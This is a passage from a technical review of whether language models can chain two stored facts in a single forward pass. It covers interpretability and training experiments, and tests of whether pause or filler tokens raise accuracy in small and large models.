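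Balesni and colleagues then tested that possibility by forcing Llama 3 8B to store the facts in the right order. They taught it the marriages while training only layers 0 to 12, then the birthplaces while training only layers 12 to 24, and finally the demonstrated two-hop questions while training all layers. They went through the three stages twice. The probability of the right two-hop answers rose slightly but stayed close to chance. The procedure also weakened the model's recall of single facts and its written reasoning, which makes the test less clean, but both remained well above zero.

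In another intervention, Balesni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on two-hop questions with an added penalty meant to make it identify the bridge. The penalty applied to the layer 10 vector at the last token of the phrase describing the bridge. In one version, that vector had to predict the bridge's name when passed through the model's output layer, a method called the logit lens. In the other, it had to resemble the name's input embedding. The model learned to do this for the demonstrated triplets but not for the held-out ones, and its accuracy without chain of thought did not improve.

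This second failure is less informative than the first because the model never formed the right bridge on the test questions, so the experiment could not show whether a correct bridge would have been enough. As Balesni and colleagues point out, the penalty also gave the model no direct incentive to use the bridge for another lookup.

### When the same models succeed

With small changes to the set-up, Llama 3 8B answered held-out two-hop questions above chance. This happened when both facts of a triplet appeared in the same training document. It also happened without any fine-tuning when the prompt contained both facts, mixed with the facts of ten other triplets.

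Neither result shows that the model can chain two stored facts. In the shared document, Russ's name comes shortly before the name of the city, so the model may learn to go directly from his name to the city's. When the facts are in the prompt, the model can find them through attention without retrieving anything from the feed-forward blocks.

A more informative success came from combining invented facts with real ones. Balesni and colleagues made 17 sets of about 20 facts linking fictional people to real things. For example, they taught Llama 3 8B that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. The model recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and knew about 65% of the real ones. Without writing any reasoning, it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions, close to a third of what its knowledge of the real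 facts would allow.

No text from before the fine-tuning could have connected a fictional person with Scala's creator, so the model must have combined the two facts itself. A 32-layer model can therefore do two lookups in one pass, and having too few layers can't be the only reason it fails completely on invented facts. Balesni and colleagues could not explain the difference. They suspected that training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to produce "Hay" as an output, while the second lookup needs the bridge, Hay, as an input.

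### The form of the bridge

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested a version of this idea on facts about entities that the model already knew, changing one fact at a time in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B. For instance, after learning that a person is now a citizen of Japan, the model had to name the head of state of that person's country. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models answered 30% of such questions correctly, compared with 51% to 54% of the same chains with their original facts. When they were wrong, they gave the bridge itself, such as "Japan", as the answer between a quarter and just over half of the time, depending on the model and the training method.

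Shi tested when the bridge entity must be available for the second lookup by inserting the model's own vector for the correct entity into the question at different layers. The vector was taken from a neutral sentence, "This is about Japan". On a test set of chains unrelated to the new facts, insertion between layers 2 and 10 of Qwen2.5-7B restored most of the accuracy that the model reached when the question named the entity. In Qwen3-8B, the useful range was layers 6 to 12. Insertion in late layers failed because even a correct bridge vector doesn't help once the second lookup has started.

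Shi then measured how close the bridge in a two-hop question comes to the vector that the model needs:

$$D = \frac{\lVert h - e \rVert^2}{\lVert e \rVert^2}$$

Here *h* is the vector at the phrase that describes the bridge ("the country of citizenship of" the person), and *e* is the vector that the original model computes at the same layer for "Japan" in the neutral sentence. At layer 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, D was 0.70 before the model learned the new fact and 0.79 afterwards. The model could now say "Japan", but *h* had moved no closer to *e*.

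The proposed remedy adds D to the training loss, along with a term that keeps the representations of other people's countries where they were. D then fell to 0.16, and the three models answered 71%, 62% and 63% of the questions correctly, more than they had with their original knowledge. When Shi instead moved the bridge towards the output or input embedding of the name, keeping everything else the same, accuracy was between 22% and 27%. Balesni and colleagues had used roughly these two targets, which may explain why their penalties failed.

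Shi also repeated the experiment with fictional people and real things, using 18 sets and 1,380 questions. Llama 3 8B answered 17% of them correctly after ordinary fine-tuning, 22% at best with the penalties of Balesni and colleagues, and 49% with the new method. When the question named the real thing directly, the model answered 67% correctly, so with the new method it combined the facts in about three quarters of the cases where it could have.

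This is the clearest evidence that missing depth is not the whole problem, because accuracy nearly tripled with no extra layers or tokens. But the result doesn't fully separate form from timing. The added term also changed the lower layers, and in Qwen2.5-7B the bridge began to move towards the right entity at layer 8, early enough for the second lookup to use it. The work is a single-author preprint and covers only bridges that the model already knew. In the fully invented triplets, Hay is as new to the model as Russ, so there is no previously learned vector for Hay to match.

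### Facts that have never served as a second hop

One explanation for that harder case comes from models trained from scratch. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-layer transformer on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities. They used 95% of the facts to build 273,600 two-hop training questions, while the other 2,000 facts appeared only on their own. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions perfectly if both facts came from the larger group. It also improved when only the first fact came from the smaller group, but when the second fact did, accuracy stayed near chance however long the model trained.

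Zhang and colleagues locate the problem in the model's upper layers. The model formed a good representation of the bridge entity by layer 5, and they could replace this representation with one taken from a different question about the same entity without losing the answer. When the model answers a one-hop question, the answer is already present at layer 5, and the layers above only have to turn it into a word. A single matrix imitated this step almost perfectly. Training therefore did not push the upper layers to learn facts that were never needed there.

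Zhang and colleagues confirmed this by training the upper layers further on the 2,000 neglected facts, which they fed in as hidden vectors instead of words. Accuracy on the questions the model had failed rose substantially, even though the training included no new two-hop examples.

Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, reached a similar conclusion by counting bits. Earlier work had found that a well-trained transformer stores about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter. If a model needs to store each fact twice, once in earlier layers for first hops and once in later layers for second hops, it should need about twice as many parameters. Take 100,000 people with 17 relations each. Naming one of 100,000 people takes 16.6 bits, so the options are roughly as follows:

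| How the model answers two-hop questions | Bits | Parameters at two bits each |
|---|---|---|
| Stores each fact once and uses it for both hops | 28 million | 14 million |
| Stores each fact twice, in earlier and later layers | 56 million | 28 million |
| Stores every two-hop answer separately | 480 million | 240 million |

Johnston and colleagues trained models of between 250,000 and 15 million parameters on such data. The models' capacity best matched storing each fact twice when they answered at once, and storing it once when they wrote out the intermediate step. Results on new questions also supported this, since a fact worked as a second hop only if it had been used as one in training. The evidence is indirect. The models stored about 1.6 bits per parameter in the one-hop case instead of two, and the researchers could not find the bridge when they probed the hidden vectors.

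Double storage would explain the results of Balesni and colleagues, although they did not test this. Their held-out facts had never served as a second hop, so the later layers might not have contained them. In the successful mixture, the second fact was always real, such as who created Scala. Pretraining text states such facts often and in many ways, and sometimes refers to Scala without naming it, so the model may already have had a usable copy in its later layers.

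*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* tested the role of such text. Karmim and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on the biographies of 100,000 fictional people, each with a friend and an enemy. For some of these people, the training text also contained combined facts, such as the birthday of a person's friend. The models then learned to answer two-hop questions about part of this group, and answered up to 76% of questions about the rest of the group correctly. They scored only 1% to 2% on people who had never appeared in a combined fact, even though they recalled up to 97% of the single facts. This held for all nine text formats the researchers used. Without combined facts in the training text, a model with 774 million parameters did no better on these people than one with 124 million.

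The wording of the combined facts affected accuracy. Text that named the friend did not help on its own, with accuracy at 2%. Text that left the friend unnamed, as the questions did, raised accuracy to 54% in ordinary sentences and 71% in a structured notation. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a general method of composition, so even the 76% accuracy may reflect little chaining. The models were also small, and a real corpus connects facts in many more ways than this one did.

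### Countries work and years do not

Differences in training text may also explain why finished models succeed on some kinds of two-hop question and fail on others. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025) built a test set called SOCRATES. They excluded questions that a model could guess and questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. Among the questions for which a model knew both facts, they measured the share it answered correctly without written reasoning, which they call latent composability. The best models reached 80% when the bridge was a country but 5% when it was a year.

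The number of possible bridges can't be the whole explanation. A model could feasibly work through all 200 or so countries in advance, but years are also a small set. One question asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, and only about 30 years have had Summer Games. A model that worked through every candidate should answer this more easily than most questions whose bridge is a country.

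Yang and colleagues found that models internally represented the bridge more often for the kinds of question they answered well. This is a correlation, but it suggests that models often fail at the first hop when the bridge is a year. The training studies offer a possible reason. Writers often refer to a country without naming it, as in "her home country's president", and then state something about it, but they rarely refer to a year as the one an actress was born in and then say who hosted that year's Olympics. A model would therefore get plenty of practice with unnamed countries and almost none with unnamed years.

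The same models did much better with chain of thought, so they did not lack the facts. Yang and colleagues did not test longer chains because they expected there might be no successes to measure. Newer models have since answered some three-hop questions without written reasoning, so the 5% figure applies to the models of that time. The gap between kinds of bridge entity is harder to dismiss, and an average over many kinds of question can hide that models do well on some and almost always fail on others.

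### What extra width could repair

These studies point to three causes of failure, which can occur together. None of the experiments added filler, so the last two columns of the table are inferences from how transformers compute.

Filler is most likely to help when recall is weak. If the model retrieves the right fact too faintly, or competing associations crowd it out, extra positions might retrieve it again and give the last column more information to use. The benefit could still be small, because identical dots receive the same information and may all repeat the same mistake. Filler is less likely to help when the bridge appears late, since it would have to prepare the second lookup before the first has finished. In a model not trained with filler, it is least likely to help when the bridge is in the wrong form.

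| Cause | Evidence | What extra width might do | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model finds the bridge too late, above the layers that hold the second fact | Back-patching corrected 32% to 66% of failures. Correct bridges that Shi inserted in late layers did not help. | Look up the second fact for several likely bridges in advance, or share out the first lookup so that it ends sooner | Return a bridge from layer 20 to layer 10, or add a copy of the second fact to the upper layers |
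| The bridge is in a form that the second lookup can't read | A different way of storing the new fact raised Llama 3 8B from 17% to 49% with no extra layers. | After suitable training, convert the bridge at additional positions, if enough layers remain | Change how the model has stored the fact, since every position uses the same weights |
| Recall is weak, or other information crowds out the result | The right answer was readable in 33% to 65% of failures. Liu and colleagues found weak recall and weak extraction. | Repeat the recall at more positions and keep parts of the computation apart | Retrieve a fact that the model lacks, or guarantee that extra positions add anything new |

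## Training experiments: models taught to use the extra tokens

Training on ordinary text does little to teach a language model to compute anything useful at a row of dots. Whether extra tokens can help with a two-hop question therefore depends on what the model has learned as well as how its layers connect. Several groups have trained models with extra tokens on tasks from reading comprehension to summing lists of digits. Most of these tasks are very different from chaining facts, but the experiments show which kinds of training lead a model to use the extra tokens.

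### Pauses from pretraining onwards

Goyal and colleagues introduced pause training. They pretrained models with 1 billion and 130 million parameters on 200 billion tokens of web text. In the pause models, about 205 of the 2,048 tokens in each sequence were pauses inserted at random positions, and text was cut from the end to make room. Every model processed the same number of tokens, so the pause models saw a tenth less text.

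The training loss skips every prediction whose target is a pause:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k:\; t_{k+1} \neq \text{pause}} \log p(t_{k+1} \mid t_1, \dots, t_k)$$

Here *t* stands for the tokens of the sequence, including pauses. If a pause falls between "Yoko" and "Ono", the loss excludes the model's prediction at "Yoko", and the model has to predict "Ono" at the pause instead, which gives it one more position to compute the name.

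Goyal and colleagues tried pauses in pretraining only, in fine-tuning only, in both and in neither. The models fine-tuned with pauses received the same number at test time. These are the larger model's scores on five of the nine tasks, in per cent and averaged over five fine-tuning runs:

| Task | No pauses | Fine-tuning only (10 / 50 pauses) | Pretraining only | Both (10 / 50 pauses) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
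| SQuAD (questions about a given passage) | 36.4 | 36.6 / 40.2 | 38.4 | 51.7 / 55.9 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 26.9 | 28.8 / 28.7 | 27.7 | 34.8 / 32.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.5 | 6.9 / 6.5 | 7.7 | 8.5 / 7.7 |
| Natural Questions (fact recall) | 23.6 | 24.3 / 23.9 | 24.3 | 24.9 / 26.9 |
| Web Questions (fact recall) | 13.7 | 9.0 / 12.4 | 15.0 | 13.8 / 16.0 |

With pauses in both stages, the larger model improved on eight of the nine tasks. The biggest gain was on SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in the passage. Goyal and colleagues report this gain as 18 points of exact match in their abstract, but the scores in their appendix give 19.5. Scores rose by 8 points on CommonsenseQA and by 1 point on GSM8K.

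They suggest that extra positions let the model spread its attention more finely over the passage, giving higher layers better material to combine. That work is parallel, whereas GSM8K problems take several steps in order. On GSM8K, the model gained one point with 10 pauses and almost nothing with 50, as one would expect if pauses add parallel computation but not sequential steps. But the tasks differ in many other ways, and a model that solves 7.5% of GSM8K problems may be too weak for the comparison to mean much.

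Natural Questions and Web Questions test recall without supporting text. The 3.3-point gain on Natural Questions is well above the variation between runs, which was about one point. The 2.3-point gain on Web Questions is less certain, because the runs varied by about 2 points and the model that had pauses only in pretraining reached 15.0% without pauses at test time. So extra positions may make a single lookup slightly more reliable. This would help with two-hop questions even if pauses did not help the model chain the two facts, since it has to recall both.

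None of the nine tasks isolates two-hop recall. Some questions may well need two facts, but the scores don't separate them from the rest and can't show whether a pause helped the model recall a fact or use one fact to find another.

Adding pauses only during fine-tuning helped much less. The model got worse on GSM8K and Web Questions, and its SQuAD score rose by less than 4 points at best. This matters in practice because someone improving a finished model can usually only fine-tune it. Goyal and colleagues conjecture that standard pretraining makes a model "quick" in its computations, which keeps it from making full use of pauses introduced later.

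The models that had pauses in both stages came to depend on them. A model fine-tuned with 10 pauses performed well with 5 to 25, but its accuracy dropped sharply with none. Part of that drop may come from the unfamiliar format. The 130-million-parameter model improved on six tasks, but not on SQuAD. Goyal and colleagues had thought a small model might benefit more from the extra capacity, but they now suspect it has too few parameters to do different things at different pauses.

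One weakness of the study is that its five runs differ only in their fine-tuning, so they don't show how much two separately pretrained models would differ by chance. The comparison between standard and pause pretraining is hard to interpret without knowing the size of that chance difference.

### One pair of numbers per dot

The pause experiments do not show what a model computes at the extra positions. Pfau and colleagues chose tasks for which they knew a working method. They trained a four-layer, 34-million-parameter Llama model from scratch on 3SUM, the task of finding three items that sum to zero.

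Take a list of four items, A = (0, 1), B = (1, 0), C = (7, 3) and D = (2, 7). It has six pairs, so six dots are enough:

| Dot | Pair | Sum modulo 10 | Item that would cancel it | In the list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | (1, 1) | (9, 9) | No |
| 2 | A and C | (7, 4) | (3, 6) | No |
| 3 | A and D | (2, 8) | (8, 2) | No |
| 4 | B and C | (8, 3) | (2, 7) | Yes, D |
| 5 | B and D | (3, 7) | (7, 3) | Yes, C |
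| 6 | C and D | (9, 0) | (1, 0) | Yes, B |

The model adds pairs of items at the dot positions and looks for a third item that matches each pair. In one more layer, it checks at the answer position whether any dot position has found a match. In this example it outputs "True" because B, C and D cancel.

With six items per list, models learned the task with or without filler. With 12 items, models with filler reached 100% accuracy and those without it 66%, which Pfau and colleagues describe as near random. The models without filler were trained for five times as many steps, so their lower accuracy was not due to ending training too early.

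Half of the training data for the models with filler consisted of written-out pair sums, so the comparison is not perfectly matched. But in a variant with eight items per list, the models without filler also trained on written reasoning, and a gap still appeared once each item contained six numbers.

Pfau and colleagues also checked that the model used the dots in its computation. They took a model trained on lists of 14 items with 184 dots, froze everything except its last attention layer, and retrained that layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them, or about 110 dots, slightly more than the 91 pairs in such a list. In a control task that a model could solve without filler, 2% of the dots were enough.

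Their other task, 2SUM-Transform, is somewhat closer to a two-hop question. The model has to count the pairs of numbers that add up to zero, but all the numbers have been shifted, and only the last input token shows which of ten shifts was used. The model must therefore undo the shift before it can match any pairs. The filler repeats the shifted numbers with dots between them.

The best of five runs reached 93.6% accuracy with filler and 78.7% without it. Models reached 75% within the first pass through the data, mostly by learning how often each answer occurs, so those without filler learned little beyond that. With written reasoning, accuracy was 95.1%.

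The two steps of 2SUM-Transform have to happen in order, but four layers are enough for both. Without filler, only the last position has access to which shift applies, so it would have to undo the shift for every number alone. Filler adds later positions, so the model can undo the shift for all the numbers in parallel. A two-hop question has no such set of inputs to process in parallel, unless the model produces a list of candidate bridges.

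The models in these experiments were tiny. Pfau and colleagues expect integer sums to be too easy to show a benefit from filler in large models, which have many more layers and can solve harder instances without it.

### Why the dots needed teaching

The success on 3SUM depended on the written pair sums in the training data. When Pfau and colleagues trained only on examples with dots, accuracy on lists of 14 items stayed at about 71% in all three runs, no better than they expected without filler. A final "True" or "False" gives the model almost no guidance on what to compute at 184 dots. When the sums are written out, the model has to produce each pair's sum at a predictable place, and it can learn to do the same computation at the dots.

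Written reasoning of a more natural kind did not help. In another experiment, Pfau and colleagues replaced the pair sums with reasoning in which each step depends on the previous result. Suppose the list is A = (1, 5), B = (7, 5), C = (2, 2) and D = (1, 3). The reasoning first adds up the first numbers of each triple and goes on to the second numbers only if the result is zero:

- A, B and C give 1 + 7 + 2 = 10, which is zero modulo 10. Their second numbers give 5 + 5 + 2 = 12, so this triple fails.
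- B, C and D give 7 + 2 + 1 = 10, and then 5 + 2 + 3 = 10, so this triple succeeds.
- The other two triples fail at the first numbers, so the written reasoning leaves them out.

Different lists produce different triples in different places, so the tenth dot has no fixed task that the model could learn from the tenth written token. Eight of nine models trained on a mixture of this reasoning and dots did no better with dots than the baseline. The ninth scored above 95% on lists of 10 items, but it kept 93% with a tenth of the dots, so it probably made little use of them.

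London and Kanade met the same obstacle when they trained two-layer transformers to decide whether a string of 20 to 300 bits contains an odd number of 1s. With only the final answer to learn from, no model did better than chance at any length. They then gave each pause token a training label of its own. The label for pause *j* says whether the string contains at least *j* ones, and the labels give the answer when one alternately adds and subtracts them:

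$$\text{parity} = t_1 - t_2 + t_3 - t_4 + \cdots$$

The string 10110 contains three 1s, so its labels are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. The result is 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 + 0 = 1, which means the number of 1s is odd. Each label depends on the whole string but not on any other label, so the pause tokens can compute all the labels at once.

With these labels, the models learned to use the pauses. Ordinary models without pauses had fallen to chance by 100 bits, but they trained on different labels. Only their last position can attend to the whole string, so each position was labeled with the parity of the bits up to that point. To separate the effect of the labels from that of the pauses, London and Kanade trained a model that reads in both directions on the pause models' labels, but without pauses. It stayed nearly perfect up to about 200 bits, and the pause models did better still. Much, but not all, of the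 benefit therefore came from having positions that can attend to the whole input.

### What a parallel demonstration of two hops would look like

People explain two-hop answers one step at a time. To find the capital of the country that contains Machu Picchu, they would write "Machu Picchu is in Peru. The capital of Peru is Lima." The second sentence depends on the first, just as later steps depended on earlier ones in the 3SUM reasoning that failed to transfer to dots. If that result carries over to two-hop questions, a model trained on a mixture of such explanations and dots would learn to chain facts in writing but not to use the dots.

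A demonstration suited to filler tokens would have to split the question into parts that don't depend on one another. It could list the capital of every country in a fixed order, "Peru: Lima. Norway: Oslo. Kenya: Nairobi", then state that Machu Picchu is in Peru and pick out Lima. Each entry can be written without knowing which country the question is about. A model trained on a mixture of such lists and rows of dots might learn to look up the same capitals at the dots.

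Nobody writes explanations like this, but a program could generate them from a database. The list needs an entry for every possible bridge, so the method would run into the same limit in training as in the forward pass. It would also need a separate list for each relation, so a model trained on capitals might not be able to use the dots to answer a question about currencies.

The evidence for this pessimistic reading comes from small models trained on one artificial task. Some recent large models benefit from filler without any special training, so large-scale pretraining may teach something the small models lacked. Pfau and colleagues expect filler use to emerge in language models if natural text contains enough problems that can be split into parallel parts and enough demonstrations of splitting them that way.

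### Replacing written steps with blanks

Gradually replacing written steps with blank tokens during training may succeed where training on a mixture of the two fails. The method comes from implicit chain of thought, in which a model first learns to write out its reasoning and then trains on examples with the steps removed one by one. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* that a version of it works for a parity problem in which only *k* of the *n* input bits matter and the model has to learn which.

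They write each bit as 1 or −1, so that the answer is the product of the *k* relevant bits. For *k* = 8, the written reasoning consists of seven products. The first four multiply pairs of bits, the next two multiply pairs of those results, and the last one is the answer. Training then has three stages:

| Stage | Written products | Blanks | What the model has learned to do unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
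| 1 | All 7 | 0 | Nothing yet |
| 2 | The last 3 | 4 | Multiply the pairs of bits |
| 3 | Only the answer | 6 | Multiply the pairs of bits, then pairs of the results |

Each stage trains one more layer. The final three-layer model computes the answer in one forward pass and stores the intermediate products in the blanks. In general, the method takes log₂ *k* stages and the same number of layers, whereas removing one product at a time would take *k* − 1 stages.

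The number of training examples grows only as a power of *n*. An earlier theorem showed that gradient-based training on final answers alone, with that many examples and limited precision, cannot do noticeably better than guessing. Huang and colleagues also report experiments consistent with their own theorem.

Here the blanks support steps that depend on one another, since the model can't multiply the results before it has them. But the model has one layer for every level of the calculation, so the blanks don't reduce the number of layers it needs. They provide positions for the calculation, and the order of training teaches the model what to compute there.

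The same approach suggests a way to teach models to answer two-hop questions with pauses. A model would first learn to write "John Lennon" before the answer, and then a pause token would replace the name. Partway through the layers at the pause token, the hidden vector would have to represent Lennon, and the later layers would have to supply his spouse. This training could push facts about marriages into the upper layers, which filler alone cannot do. But it might do so only for marriages that appear in two-hop training questions, because in earlier experiments models could not use facts as a second hop if those facts had never served as one in training.

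The theorem does not extend directly to two-hop questions. Huang and colleagues analyse a simplified transformer with a specially designed attention mask, in which attention depends only on position, so a given blank always multiplies the same two values. In a two-hop question, however, the first result determines which stored fact the model needs next.

*Learning through Internalization* (2026) also supports gradual removal. It studies tasks in which a simple machine updates its state with every input symbol, such as keeping a running total modulo some number. Four-layer transformers trained only on the final state failed to learn the result of 15 to 25 such steps. They succeeded with written steps, and also when training gradually removed the written steps. In some cases even a one-layer model succeeded.

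One layer can't carry out 15 updates in a row, so these models must use another method. A model could compute a running total by adding up all the inputs at once, but there is no similar shortcut for connecting arbitrary stored facts, such as who performed a song and whom that person married.

### Gains that need no computation at the pauses

Pause training also changes what a model learns at its other positions, so a higher score afterwards doesn't prove that the pauses do useful work. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics*, compared different places for the pauses while keeping their number the same. They fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on written solutions to mathematics and programming problems. The scores are averages over five mathematics and four programming benchmarks:

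| Place of the pauses | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| No pauses | 51.4 | 65.2 |
| Between question and solution | 50.5 | 66.6 |
| Random places in the solution | 49.7 | 65.3 |
| Before tokens to which the model gives low probability | 46.4 | 66.9 |
| Between reasoning steps or lines of code | 53.9 | 67.7 |
| The same, but the model also learns to write the pauses | 51.3 | 64.9 |

Pauses clearly improved scores in both code and mathematics only when they were placed between steps and excluded from the training loss. Pauses between the question and the solution, where filler goes in a two-hop test, raised the code score by 1.4 points but lowered the mathematics score by 0.9. A 2025 method that places pauses before tokens that are hard for the model to predict lowered the mathematics score by 5 points.

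The gain of 2.5 points in mathematics is fragile because 2 of those points come from four more correct answers on AMC23, one of the five benchmarks, which has only 40 problems. However, pauses between steps also beat ordinary fine-tuning on the mathematics average in the five other models that Kim and colleagues tested.

They attribute the gains to better retention of what the model knew before fine-tuning. In a small experiment, they trained a transformer on one kind of number sequence and then on another. It learned the new kind equally well with or without pauses, but its loss on the old kind ended at about 1.5 with a pause after every token and about 6 without pauses.

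Kim and colleagues tested this more directly in a second experiment using reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practising on problems and receiving a reward for correct answers. The model wrote its answers without pauses, and the researchers inserted pauses only when they computed how to update it. The average score was still 1.3 points higher than with standard reinforcement learning for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.4 points higher for a larger one. Extra computation during those answers can't explain these gains, although they are small.

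What a model learns from training with pauses can't by itself explain the largest gains from pause pretraining. On SQuAD, Goyal and colleagues' model improved by 19.5 points with pauses throughout, but by only 2 points when it was pretrained with pauses and tested without them. Any experiment on two-hop questions would still need a control that is trained with pauses and tested without them.

Vennam, Valente and colleagues (2024) reported a negative result in *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* after fine-tuning a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model with extra tokens. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 6.3% to 4.5%, while training on written reasoning raised it to 18.7%. The tokens made no difference on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. A small model trained from scratch to multiply two-digit numbers improved from 0% to 7.3% with the tokens, but reached 91.9% with written calculations.

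Vennam and colleagues blame the single embedding that all the extra tokens share. They argue that it receives contradictory training signals from different contexts, and found that it hardly moved from its starting value. When they used two tokens with separate embeddings, both moved. But they don't report that this improved accuracy, and Goyal and colleagues obtained large gains with a single embedding. A simpler reading is that the results match the earlier finding that pauses introduced only at fine-tuning have little effect or do some harm.

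### The missing two-hop experiment

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have trained a model to use pause tokens on two-hop questions about facts stored in its weights and compared it with a model trained the same way without them. Training studies of two-hop recall have tested other changes, such as running a model's layers more than once, which Zhang and Chen (2026) compare with standard transformers in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*.

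The closest experiment uses an artificial network of facts. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to memorise a graph in which many separate paths lead outwards from one root. The models learned each link as a separate fact, then had to write out a whole path from the root when given its last node.

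If a path runs from the root through A and B to C, a model that receives C must name A right after the root. Working this out from the links takes two lookups, from C to B and from B to A, and longer paths take more. Training included every link in the test paths but none of the complete paths. The models learned to do this on graphs with thousands of nodes. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues put pause tokens after the prompt, in both training and testing, accuracy rose sooner, and more pauses sped it up further.

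This shows that pauses can help a model learn a task over stored facts, but probably not by helping it chain lookups. Noroozizadeh and colleagues attribute the success to how the model arranges its embeddings. Nodes on the same path end up close together, even when the model has trained only on single links, so it can find A from C in roughly one step. They also report that pauses help the model learn faster, not that pauses let it learn something it could not otherwise learn. Their graph has one kind of link, while a question about a performer's spouse combines two relations.

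A direct test could use existing material, such as the invented people and cities of Balesni and colleagues. It would train one version of the same model to answer immediately, one with pauses from pretraining onwards, and one to write out the bridge, which pauses would gradually replace during training. It would keep some facts out of all two-hop training questions. The test should also vary the number of possible bridges. If pauses helped when the bridge was one of 20 countries but not when it was one of 20,000 people, the model would probably be looking up many candidates in parallel. Equal gains in both cases would suggest stronger or faster recall of each fact.

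## Tests of finished models: does filler raise accuracy?

Adding dots to a prompt requires no training, so anyone with access to a finished model can try it. Early tests mostly found that filler made no difference. But since late 2025, several newer models have answered more questions correctly with filler than without it, apparently without special training. Most of these questions involve arithmetic, and few require a model to use one stored fact to find another.

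### Early null results

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether chain of thought improves answers mainly by letting the model compute at more positions, regardless of the words it writes. They replaced the written reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter assistant model with rows of ellipses, ranging in length from zero to the longest of 100 pieces of reasoning the model had written for the same question. Accuracy did not rise on any of eight multiple-choice tasks. It fell slightly on some, including TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA, perhaps because the model had rarely seen such sequences in training.

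This was a weak test for most of the tasks, because written reasoning itself raised accuracy by less than 5 points on six of them and lowered it on a seventh. Written reasoning helped much only on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, where it raised accuracy from 28% to 43%. Filler reproduced none of that gain.

GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 showed no benefit from filler in other tests that year either. But GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K school mathematics problems rose by about 10 percentage points when it first wrote out irrelevant text, and the gain appeared again with a slightly different prompt. GPT-4 did not improve on number sequences, and its results on addition and greatest common divisors showed no clear trend.

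In early 2025, adding dots to the prompt still did not help seven widely used models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, according to Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*. They mainly tested giving the model the whole prompt twice, which significantly improved results in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test and significantly worsened them in none. To check whether the extra length alone was responsible, they also padded the prompt with dots to the same length and told the model to ignore them.

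Repeating a prompt can help because the model processes the text again after seeing the question, whereas dots give it no text to reprocess. One of their tests gives the model a list of 50 names and then asks for the 25th. In the first copy, the list comes before the question, so nothing marks the 25th name as important. In the second copy, every name can attend to the question. Repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy on this test from 21% to 97%. A gain from repeating a question is therefore poor evidence that empty positions would help.

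### The reversal

In December 2025, Greenblatt reported that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.2% of a set of competition mathematics problems when it had to answer immediately, and 51.1% when the numbers from 1 to 300 came between the problem and the answer. Repeating the problem several times produced a similar gain. Small models had learned to use filler dots only from carefully designed training data, so large-scale training may now produce a similar ability as a by-product.

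Newer models are probably not the only reason for the change. Greenblatt's prompts also included solved examples, which can change whether filler helps. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 17 kinds of filler on four-digit multiplication with Qwen3-235B, an open model. At one filler length, 13 of the 17 lowered accuracy when the prompt contained no solved examples, but all 17 raised it when the prompt contained ten. The average change was a loss of 1.8 points without examples and a gain of 2.1 points with ten. Some of the earlier null results may therefore have occurred because the prompt format was unfamiliar to the model.

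### Four tasks on open models

Brauer and colleagues ran the broadest tests of filler on questions that involve stored facts. They used DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two open models that had not received reinforcement learning for written reasoning. Each prompt contained an instruction to answer immediately, five solved examples, the question, the filler and the cue "Answer:", in that order. The instruction mentioned the filler, and the solved examples also included it.

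The filler was dots, counting numbers, the alphabet, or a scrambled version of the numbers or the alphabet. It ranged from a few items to several hundred. All lengths used the same questions, so the model's answers to each question can be compared with and without filler.

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | The age at which Mozart died plus 93 | 54% → 72% | Not reported |
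| Two-fact addition | The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter position | The last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | If bec = 50 and cad = 2 × bec − 21, what is 2 × cad − 29? | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

The one-fact questions draw on ages at death, atomic numbers and other facts, such as the number of vertebrae in an animal. Brauer and colleagues kept a fact only if the model gave it correctly at least three times out of four when asked for it alone. DeepSeek V3 could therefore recall most of the facts behind its errors separately, but could not reliably retrieve a fact and add a number to it in one pass. Its accuracy reached about 72% with 100 to 500 dots, numbers or letters.

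Solving the equations requires no stored facts. Each prompt defines five variables with nonsense names, some of which are irrelevant to the question. The original version was so hard for Kimi K2 that Brauer and colleagues gave it an easier one, with smaller constants and 2 as the only multiplier. The two models' scores on this task therefore can't be compared, but each model's gain is clear.

Accuracy generally rose with the amount of filler, levelled off, and then fell when the filler became very long. The table shows results for the best filler length, which slightly overstates the gains because the best of several noisy results is usually partly due to luck.

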